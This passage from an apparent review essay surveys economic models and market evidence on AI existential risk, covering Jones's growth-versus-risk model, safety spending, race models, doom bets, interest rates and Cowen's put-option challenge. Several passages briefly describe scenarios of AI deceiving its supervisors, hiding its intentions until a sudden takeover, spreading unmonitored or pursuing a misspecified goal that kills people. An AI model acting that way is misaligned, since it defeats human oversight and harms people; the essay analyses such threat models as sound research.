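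Cowen repeated the demand more bluntly in the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (15 May 2023). He said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end, and that after twenty years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the passage. He said people worried about Covid or climate change could point to models, and others could inspect the assumptions and test the results against data. He invited people who feared AI to "join the discourse of science" in the same way.

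That invitation also implied publishing where outside specialists would review the work. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), a reply to Cowen's April post, complained that LessWrong's writers had little incentive to take their arguments outside the site and ignored relevant academic work.

### The models that already existed

Some readers answered that Cowen had overlooked several models. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson's takeoff model covers the next period, from AI that can do about a fifth of all mental work to AI that can do all of it. Roodman and Hanson had modelled the growth of the world economy, and Yudkowsky had written equations for reinvestment.

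All of these are about the speed or timing of progress. A person could accept every equation in them and still expect AI to be harmless, so they don't answer Cowen's question about how the world ends.

Carlsmith's premise-by-premise estimate does cover catastrophe, as does a "Drake equation" for dangerous AI by the blogger Rohit Krishnan, which New Savanna reproduces. The original Drake equation multiplies factors to estimate the number of detectable alien civilisations. Krishnan multiplies nine, which he assumes are independent. A commenter on the forum post doubted that Cowen would like Carlsmith's version, and objected that it assumes catastrophe requires every premise to hold, when there may be many separate routes to it.

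The bigger difference between these estimates and what Cowen wanted is that in an economic model, people and firms respond to incentives, so changing a tax or a contract changes the outcome. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities makes the reasoning explicit, but estimating the effect of a different contract requires guessing the probabilities again.

One commenter built a small simulation in response to the challenge. In the simulation, alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. The commenter sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

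### The charge of false precision

Another commenter opposed using a model at all, arguing that nobody knows which technical paths AI will take or what preferences an advanced system would have, so any mathematics would be "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from a lecture in which Hayek warned economists against imitating physics, and Cowen had just accused Alexander of ignoring Hayek. Others pointed out that people take the risk of a war with China seriously without demanding equations, and instead ask specialists who have studied the two governments.

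The objection is awkward for Cowen because, if specific long-run scenarios deserve as little weight as he said in March, a model of one of them doesn't deserve much either. Climate models are also a demanding comparison, since they rest on known physics and a long temperature record, whereas human extinction has no past cases to study.

He could reply that models do more than forecast. They can show that two assumptions conflict, or that a conclusion depends almost entirely on one number. This is a good reply, and an economist soon provided an example.

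### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, lectured on AI and existential risk at Markus' Academy (2023) on 26 May, eleven days after Cowen's interview came out. The working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), followed in November, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024.

Suppose that running advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but carries a probability δ each year of killing everyone. After T years,

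consumption is c = c₀·e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT)

Society chooses T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume c for ever. If u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consuming c, and being dead counts as zero, society should maximise

e^(−δT) · u(c₀·e^(gT))

Population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice. One more year of AI adds g·c·u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption, and costs δ·u(c) in expected loss of life. It is worth continuing until the two are equal, which happens when

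v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption was about $40,000, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches g/δ.

How quickly v rises depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ. With a higher γ, the wellbeing added by each extra dollar falls faster as people get richer. Jones set today's consumption to 1 and tried growth of 10% a year, about five times the American average, with an extinction risk of 1% a year, so g/δ is 10.

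| Risk aversion γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when it is best to stop | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ at 1, it is optimal to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. With γ at 2, it is optimal to stop using AI after less than five years.

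The reason is that utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and 6.98 for someone 55 times richer. It can never reach 7, so even infinite wealth would add only a sixth to the value of being alive. At γ = 1, utility is 6 + ln c, which has no ceiling, and the same 55-fold rise takes it from 6 to 10.

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. That is below 6, so nobody should run the AI for any value of γ in the table. The break-even risk is a sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two values for the risk "completely made up".

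People who feared false precision could cite this result, since a one-point change in a made-up number moves the answer from forty years of AI to none. But the model is also how we know the answer is so sensitive. It shows, in addition, that people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether it is worth the risk. Poor people have more to gain from growth, so they should accept more risk. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and should accept an annual risk of up to 4%.

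### Longer lives change the answer

Jones's other version of the model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or succeeds. Jones uses it to calculate how large a risk is worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

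| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Each entry is the highest acceptable chance of extinction, taken from the 2023 working paper. In slides from July, Jones (2025) summarised the limit as 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3 and there are no medical gains.

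At γ = 2, going from fast growth to infinite wealth barely changes the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate raises it about sixfold. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of longer life, because dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss to the person who dies. Jones discounts future wellbeing at 1% a year, and the 1% death rate raises the effective discount rate to 2%. Halving deaths lowers that rate to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and alone justifies a 25% risk of catastrophe.

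Alexander later estimated a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100. If a society believed this estimate, Jones's figures with γ at 2 imply that it should refuse an AI that only made people richer but accept one that also halved deaths. Longer lives are therefore a better argument for Cowen's supporters than growth is, provided they expect AI to extend life a great deal.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took the point much further. If people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it at once increases expected lifespan whenever

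(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. Bostrom then added the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Waiting pays if the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a middling rate. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting gains little while people keep dying of other causes.

These results depend on counting only people alive now. They also treat a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with centuries of extra life for the rest. Most people would surely reject the second. Jones makes the same assumption and notes that many people consider extinction worse than an equal number of separate deaths, which would lower the acceptable risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for hurrying abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom advised readers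 not to fixate on the specific numbers.

A formal model makes mistakes easier to find. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* added a possible pause to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had returned answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and that with corrected code a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

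In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) next assumed that AI is coming and asked how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

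The answer also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year of national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if people care nothing for future generations.

Jones ran ten million simulations with different values, drawing the risk from anywhere between 0% and 2%. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of output, and in 65% of runs it was at least 1%. But in a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Roughly, spending is worthwhile only if

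(share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove) × (years available) × (value of removing all the removable risk, in years of output) > 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

This result is hard for a sceptic to dismiss, because it holds even if the risk is only 1% and distant descendants are given no weight. It fits Cowen's support for alignment research, though it implies spending far more than a grant programme would. Its weak point is the assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk, and in the July slides Jones was still asking what evidence anyone had on that.

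Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, added a reason for caution. Production depends on many linked tasks, so growth stays slow until AI can do nearly all of them, but an attacker with AI may need to disrupt only one to do great harm. In the earlier model's terms, the growth (g) may arrive later than the risk (δ).

### Models of how things go wrong

Jones puts the danger in by hand and never explains how AI would kill anyone. Some other economists have tried to.

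In October 2023 Cowen welcomed a paper by Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes, writing in the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". Ely and Szentes (2024) describe firms that use machines to produce goods and also to produce and promote other machines. Some machines distort production in favour of more machines. If people can't see perfectly what each machine is doing, the self-promoting ones spread and, without any machine having to rebel, the only stable outcome of competition leaves people with catastrophically little to consume.

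Cowen suggested changes that might soften the result. Machines might become more expensive to copy as their number grows, or the self-promoting ones might prey on other machines instead of people. As he read the draft, people could defend themselves only by destroying bad machines they detected, and he wanted to let them offer contracts as well. Everyone could see which assumption he was disputing, which was the kind of discussion he had asked for in April.

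In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model extinction more directly. They assume that AI has taken over most decisions and has a slightly wrong goal. Suppose people need two goods, C₁ and C₂, but the AI maximises a measure that counts only C₁. Every unit of C₂ uses resources and adds nothing to that measure, so the AI cuts C₂ to its minimum, usually zero. If C₂ is fresh water or breathable air, people die even though the AI is not trying to harm them. In another version, the AI pursues growth correctly but overlooks a danger that rises with consumption, so extinction becomes certain in the long run.

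They conclude that society should pay a lot to reduce even a small risk, and that if γ is above 1, it may be better not to build such an AI. They also worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and company heads who mind risk much less than most people do.

The mathematics makes Yudkowsky's point about incomplete goals precise. It doesn't show that real training will produce such goals or that people would let the AI act on them, which are the two steps Cowen's assumptions were about.

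In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model the companies instead. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that stays out would still be destroyed in a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too. This partly supports Mowshowitz's hope that labs could learn to coordinate. It also bears on Anthropic's delay, although six weeks is a weak commitment.

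Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies similar methods to current proposals for slowing AI. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. In Gan's example, the most advanced model would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. A lab that devotes all its computers to safety can halve the danger in 2.9 months, so the nearly six halvings needed would take about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay. Both promises therefore fail if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

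Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the same 75% and describes its settings as an illustrative scenario. Any agreement between the two models that slowing down is valuable comes partly from this shared input. The length of the takeoff also matters, since pauses in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) remove less risk when the takeoff would have lasted three years anyway.

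### Has anyone met the demand?

Cowen's claim that no model exists is no longer true. Economists have stated their assumptions, and at least one has published a model in a leading journal, but they have done much less to make claims about the danger testable.

| Model | Where the chance of catastrophe comes from |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith | A personal judgement about each premise |
| Ely and Szentes | Competition between machines that people can't fully monitor |
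| Jones | A number chosen for illustration |
| Growiec and Prettner | A wrong goal, assumed along with the takeover |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | An assumed link between safety spending and risk |
| Gan | Forecasters' judgements |

Only Ely and Szentes derive the catastrophe from the behaviour of firms and machines, and they have no data on how often machines promote themselves unnoticed. The field has models of the effects of a catastrophe but, unlike climate science, no tested model of how it would happen.

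This may be why the models seem to have changed few minds among the bloggers. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible can put a negligible number into Jones's equations and conclude that AI development should continue, while someone who expects doom can put in 75% and conclude that it should stop. Cowen gave Ely and Szentes credit but didn't say that they had made him more worried. He posted Bostrom's abstract without comment in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He also signed a 2026 statement by hundreds of economists and AI researchers that doesn't include extinction among its three propositions. As Cato Institute's *AI must we act now* summarises them, they concern AI's growing power, the riches and job losses it may bring, and the need to prepare.

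## Do bets and market prices show what people believe?

Anyone can choose a probability of catastrophe for Jones's equations without risking money. Economists tend to take a belief more seriously when its holder has money at stake. Caplan has therefore bet against people who expect AI to end the world, and Cowen has asked why such people don't bet against the stock market.

### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

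In January 2017 Yudkowsky took $100 from Caplan and promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

In a bet on the end of the world, the person who expects it has to get the money first, because nobody would be left to pay him if he won. Caplan therefore gave Yudkowsky $100 up front, which Yudkowsky can spend while the world lasts, and Caplan makes a profit if the world survives.

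The implied odds depend on interest rates, because Caplan gives up 13 years of earnings on his $100. If R is the interest rate he could get elsewhere, after inflation, and p is the chance that AI ends the world in time, the bet is fair when

100 × (1 + R)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p)

| Interest rate elsewhere, after inflation | Chance of doom by 2030 that makes the bet fair |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
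| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At a real interest rate of 2%, Yudkowsky should like the bet if he puts the chance of doom above 35%, and Caplan should like it if he puts the chance lower. At 5.5%, Caplan could double his money without betting. He called the deal mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since mortgages would also go unpaid if the world ended. He thought it made sense only as a way for two well-known people to put their predictions on record.

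Yudkowsky explained in the same comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, and that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He warned that his bet with Caplan didn't necessarily express a strong view about the odds, so the best-known wager in the dispute is weak evidence of what he believed.

Two later bets are more serious. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around in 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet of the same kind that Colbourn had already made. The person betting against him, who guesses that the yearly risk of extinction is one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. He gets back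 twice as much after inflation, a return of about 20% a year, if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027.

The odds implied by Caplan's new bet also depend on the interest rate at which Colbourn could have borrowed elsewhere. If he could borrow for four years at 2% after inflation, he should accept the bet only if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above 46%. If his alternative was an unsecured loan at 15%, a chance of about 13% would be enough.

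### Why such bets stay small

A pessimist gains from the money only if he spends it before the world ends, but he must be able to repay double if it doesn't. Setting the repayment aside leaves him nothing extra to enjoy, but otherwise the optimist may never get paid. One commenter on the 2017 bet pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how firmly he expected doom. Another thought the sums were too small, and spread over too many years, to show that anyone was sincere.

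Sending the money to PauseAI partly solves this problem, because the pessimist can use it to try to prevent the catastrophe. Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is barely about extinction. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but doesn't know whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if Caplan judges it plausible that a dramatic change of either kind has happened by the end of 2044. Both this bet and Caplan's separate bet on AI exam results can only help to settle whether AI matters a great deal.

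Caplan also makes an argument that doesn't require a counterparty who trusts the pessimist. He says that people who took their own expectation of AI doom seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claims to be doing so. Whether they would depends on how likely they think doom is each year. The same calculation is the basis of a more ambitious argument about world interest rates.

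### The argument from interest rates

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors as a whole did not expect AI to transform the world soon, whether by enriching people or by killing them. Cowen, who called the three economists some of his favourite thinkers, publicised their essay in the Marginal Revolution post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023).

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people think either, borrowers have to offer more to get anyone to lend, and interest rates rise. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule, here with a term for extinction:

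r = ρ + δ + γ·g

The real interest rate, r, is what a lender earns after inflation. ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the growth of consumption. γ is risk aversion, as in Jones's model. With the values Chow and colleagues used, 1% for ρ and 1 for γ, the rule gives the following rates.

| What people expect | δ | g | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no extinction risk | 0% | 2% | 3% |
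| An AI boom | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| A 50% chance of extinction within ten years | 6.9% | 2% | 9.9% |
| A 20% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly | 0.3% | 2% | 3.3% |

The real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data the three economists used.

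They also added uncertainty to the model. Using Cotra's forecasts of when AI will transform the economy, and a 15% chance that such an AI kills everyone, they got a 30-year rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if no such AI ever arrives. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years would add 13. They concluded that transformative AI was probably further off than many people in the field thought, or else investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

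This is good evidence that investors in 2022 weren't expecting explosive growth or imminent extinction, but poor evidence on the question Cowen and Alexander disagree on. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that the AI is unaligned from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Low rates therefore count against optimists who expect an AI boom as much as against pessimists. The result in the last row of the table, which uses Alexander's later estimate, is so close to the result for ordinary growth that nobody could detect the difference in bond prices.

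The same row counts against Caplan's point about borrowing. A yearly extinction risk of 0.3% justifies paying about 0.3 percentage points more interest on a loan, which is no reason to borrow massively. Caplan's argument works better against Yudkowsky, because a 95% chance of doom spread over the next twenty years would mean a yearly risk of about 15%, which would make nearly any mortgage a bargain.

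Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. They also mention a few papers finding that people saved less during the Cold War if they thought nuclear war was more likely. They found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction.

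### Objections to reading beliefs from rates

Traders have a reason to correct the price of a neglected share, because they profit when others notice the mispricing. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay, doubted that anyone has a similar reason to correct interest rates that misjudge the risk of extinction. A fund might pay an analyst to work out what a company is worth, but nobody will pay one to find out whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10% so that clients can spend their savings in time.

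Chow and colleagues thought investors could profit by shorting long-term government bonds, which means betting that their prices will fall. If real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value. Christiano has written that he made such a bet. But the trade pays only if other investors come to agree before the catastrophe. The economists accepted that it would fail in a foom (a sudden jump in AI capability) that killed everyone overnight, though they thought anyone using that excuse should also explain why investors would miss every sign beforehand.

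Other objections concern the growth half of the argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker points out that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something wonderful in 2040 that nobody can buy today, people may save more for it and interest rates may fall. The academic version of the essay, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), accepts this exception and adds that rates can fall if AI makes future consumption much less certain. Neither point applies to extinction, since people don't save for goods they don't expect to live to buy.

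Maresca (2025) describes a different reason for interest rates to rise. If people expect their share of the wealth created by AI to depend on how much they already own, they will compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, which could push rates up well before any breakthrough. A rise in rates would then partly reflect this competition.

### Bond yields around new AI models

If investors' beliefs about AI affect bond prices, they should move when people learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this using major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Under the simple theory, a release that makes transformative AI look closer should raise long-term bond yields, the returns investors get from holding those bonds.

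Yields on American government bonds fell instead. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, which is large for these bonds, and lasted about six weeks. It usually began some days before a model's release, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some of the models. To check that this wasn't chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes in yields around them. The result held for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release but was less certain for 30.

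They then used the forecasting site Metaculus to sort the releases. Forecasters brought forward their expected date for general AI around the time of 17 releases and pushed it back around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress. Andrews told MIT's Sloan business school that he had expected signs of rising growth expectations and found the decline very surprising.

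In the standard model with γ at 2, the average fall in yields means that investors lowered either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points. Faster AI progress would be an odd reason to expect less growth, so the standard model is probably missing something. The gains from AI might go mainly to rich people who save most of what they earn, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Either could lower yields even if investors expect more growth.

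Extinction risk alone can't explain the pattern, because the prices of ordinary bonds rose relative to those of inflation-linked bonds with the same long maturities. A change in the chance that everyone dies would affect both alike, since both would be worthless if that happened.

In its 2025 post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Marginal Revolution wrote "No" above the abstract of an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, which covered only the releases of 2023 and 2024. By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi were arguing that the movements in bond yields suggest investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Both interpretations start from falling yields. However, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open-weight ones. Bond prices probably contain information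 about AI, but economists don't yet agree on what it is.

### Cowen's challenge

Cowen's version is simpler and more personal. He asks people who fear AI whether they are short the market, and in October 2024 he published ten of the answers he had heard in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024). He called them "first-order wrong", meaning that a better defence might exist but that these were ways of avoiding the question. They included:

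- Why should I have to gamble?
- My friends and I made a lot of money on Nvidia.
- I don't know when the world will end.
- How can I cash in if the end is very sudden?
- If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?

Cowen mostly left his readers to work out the mistakes in these answers. The answer about gambling is the easiest to refute, because someone who owns shares and fears a crash already stands to lose from one, and betting on falling prices reduces that risk. Not knowing the date makes the bet more expensive, since the buyer must renew it every year, but people insure their houses without knowing when a fire might happen. The answers about a sudden end and about having no use for money are better than Cowen allowed, because they are right if nothing goes visibly wrong beforehand.

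Cowen addressed that condition in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, written the same month, after a debate at a conference in Berkeley. Several people there had told him that the end would come as a complete surprise because a powerful AI would hide its intentions. Cowen replied that if share prices never fall in advance, years of new evidence and argument will have failed to persuade even a few more investors. He thought that predicting one's own ideas would stop spreading was a sign of a weak position.

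But people can become more afraid of AI without share prices falling. Suppose a share pays a yearly dividend D that grows at a rate g, and investors discount future income at a rate k, plus any yearly risk of extinction δ. The share is then worth

D / (k + δ − g)

If k is four percentage points above g and nobody fears extinction, the price is 25 times the dividend. If investors come to believe in an extinction risk of 1% a year, the price falls by a fifth, to 20 times the dividend. So Cowen is right that prices could move a lot if the worriers' views spread modestly. But if the same evidence also convinces investors that dividends will grow one percentage point faster, the price returns to 25 times the dividend. Evidence that AI is powerful often supports both beliefs, which is partly why Chow and colleagues rejected share prices as a measure of AI risk.

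### The quarrel of August and September 2026

Chivers made much the same point in the remark that restarted the argument. He expected AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller but real chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless.

Cowen answered on Marginal Revolution that a person can prepare for both good and bad outcomes by holding shares and also buying put options far "out of the money", which are cheap because they pay nothing unless prices fall a long way. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them, without borrowing, and treating the money as a mistaken insurance policy if nothing happens. He thought that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which the owner could sell the puts at a profit before anyone dies. He suggested that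 worriers who wouldn't buy the puts didn't, deep down, expect AI to turn out so badly.

A Twitter user replied that by the time any humans started to worry about a takeover, AIs would already control all the infrastructure. In a second post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen pointed out that this person was already worried. He found it absurd that someone could see the danger coming while other people and investors learned nothing from, say, a growing series of cyberattacks.

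In the same post, Cowen answers objections from Wiblin, who interviews researchers for a podcast. By Cowen's account, one objection was that someone worried about AI can't tell which shares to bet against. Cowen replied that the danger then can't be very systemic, since a general disaster would bring down the whole index. Another was uncertainty about timing, which he thought people could handle by buying a series of short contracts.

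Yglesias thought Cowen had misunderstood what the worriers expect from markets. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might kill everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more. People concerned about AI safety had given Yglesias mostly bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia or getting a job at Anthropic and taking some of the pay in shares. Some recommended out-of-the-money call options, which pay only if the market rises steeply. He wrote that for an investor, the opposite of their position is that AI is all a bubble. He also found it a little embarrassing for them that their position looks so much like ordinary AI optimism. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints an earlier reply to Cowen with a similar conclusion in its title, "The end times portfolio is long".

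Cowen had already called long positions easy bets, because shares usually earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI. That is a fair criticism of buying Nvidia shares, but not of buying the call options, which expire worthless if the boom doesn't come. People who buy the options are betting that AI will be transformative, but not that it will be dangerous, which is the claim Cowen doubts.

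### Five thousand dollars a year in three futures

Suppose that a one-year put on a share index pays out if the index falls by more than 30%, and that it costs, say, 1% of the value of the shares it covers. A buyer who spends $5,000 on a new put each year can then cover $500,000 of shares. If the index halves before the current put expires, the put pays for the fall beyond 30%, which is 20% of $500,000, or $100,000.

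| Future | Total spent on puts | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom for ten years | $50,000 | $0 | −$50,000 |
| Visible crisis in year five, then catastrophe | $25,000 | $100,000 | +$75,000 |
| Sudden end in year five | $25,000 | $0 | −$25,000 |

The puts make money only if there is a visible crisis. In a boom, the loss of $5,000 a year is bearable for someone who owns $500,000 of shares, since it is 1% of their value and the shares are rising. For someone with $50,000, it is a tenth of their savings every year. If the world ends suddenly, Cowen notes, a buyer who used savings dies without having consumed any less. That is true only if they would never have spent the money otherwise. They could also have given it to alignment research.

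A successful put pays 20 times its price, so buying one is profitable on average if the chance of such a crash is above 5% a year. The next table shows what someone worried about AI must believe for AI alone to account for that 5%.

| Chance of AI catastrophe within ten years | Average chance per year | Share of catastrophes that must begin with a market crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | Even all of them would not be enough |
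| 33% | 3.9% | Even all of them would not be enough |
| 50% | 6.7% | 75% |
| 95% | 26% | 19% |

Ordinary crashes make the puts more attractive. If the index would halve for unrelated reasons in one year out of fifty, AI has to add only three percentage points to reach the 5% threshold. Someone in the 33% row should then buy if about three-quarters of catastrophes give this kind of warning. Cowen could also say that insurance is worth buying at a loss, because money is more useful in a crisis. If each dollar is worth twice as much then, the threshold falls to 2.5%. But if everyone dies a few months after the crash, the payout may be worth less than usual, unless the owner can use it to reduce the danger or, as Cowen proposed, to relieve suffering in Somalia for a few years.

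So the argument depends mainly on how likely it is that a visible warning will make prices fall a long way before the contract expires. If the index fell 20% a year for three years, it would lose almost half its value, but none of these puts would pay at expiry.

Events in 2026 give some support to each side. In February, Citrini Research published a blog post describing a scenario in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% and causes a financial crisis in 2028. The post briefly shook share prices, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Cowen and Smith both dismissed the scenario, but the episode shows that investors can react to a frightening story about AI long before anything happens, as Cowen's argument requires.

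The warnings about loss of control had less obvious effects. The July statement by AI developers' employees and Amodei's first essay on pacing were both public by the end of September, but Kotlikoff (2026) reports in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index did not peak until 6 October. By the start of November it had fallen 8%, far too little for the put in the example to pay off. These warnings changed what some AI companies did without causing a crash, so Cowen was too quick to assume that prices must fall if evidence persuades people.

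### What can be inferred from not buying puts

Someone who worries about AI but buys no puts may think that catastrophe is unlikely in the next few years, that it will come without a market crash, or that AI companies will make huge profits until shortly before it happens. None of these beliefs implies that AI is safe. A 5% risk over twenty years, which was Aschenbrenner's estimate, is not by itself a reason to buy the puts in the example.

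Cowen's challenge is hardest to answer for people who think catastrophe is likely and near, and who expect a shocking accident to alarm everyone first. If they have money to spare and haven't considered buying puts, they probably haven't thought through what they believe, or don't believe all of it. Yudkowsky's theory of a sudden takeoff gives him a better excuse for not buying them, but he then has to answer Cowen's question of how he can foresee what nobody else will notice in time.

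Buying puts wouldn't prove much either, because someone who fears an ordinary collapse in overpriced AI shares, as Kotlikoff does, has a good reason to buy the same contracts. A sceptic who thinks AI is a bubble could pass Cowen's test more easily than someone who thinks AI will kill everyone.

Saving would be a better test than puts, because a person who expects to die early should save less whether or not the catastrophe comes with a warning. A researcher could compare the pension contributions of people who fear AI with those of people of similar age and income who don't. The difference should be large for people who share Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk and expect the end within twenty years, but too small to notice for people who share Alexander's estimate.

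## Would a superintelligence trade with humans or displace them?

Hanson has argued since 2009 that even AIs far more capable than people might honour people's retirement savings, provided that humans and AIs live under the same law. Smith has added that people might not need to live on savings, because they could keep earning good wages however capable AI became.

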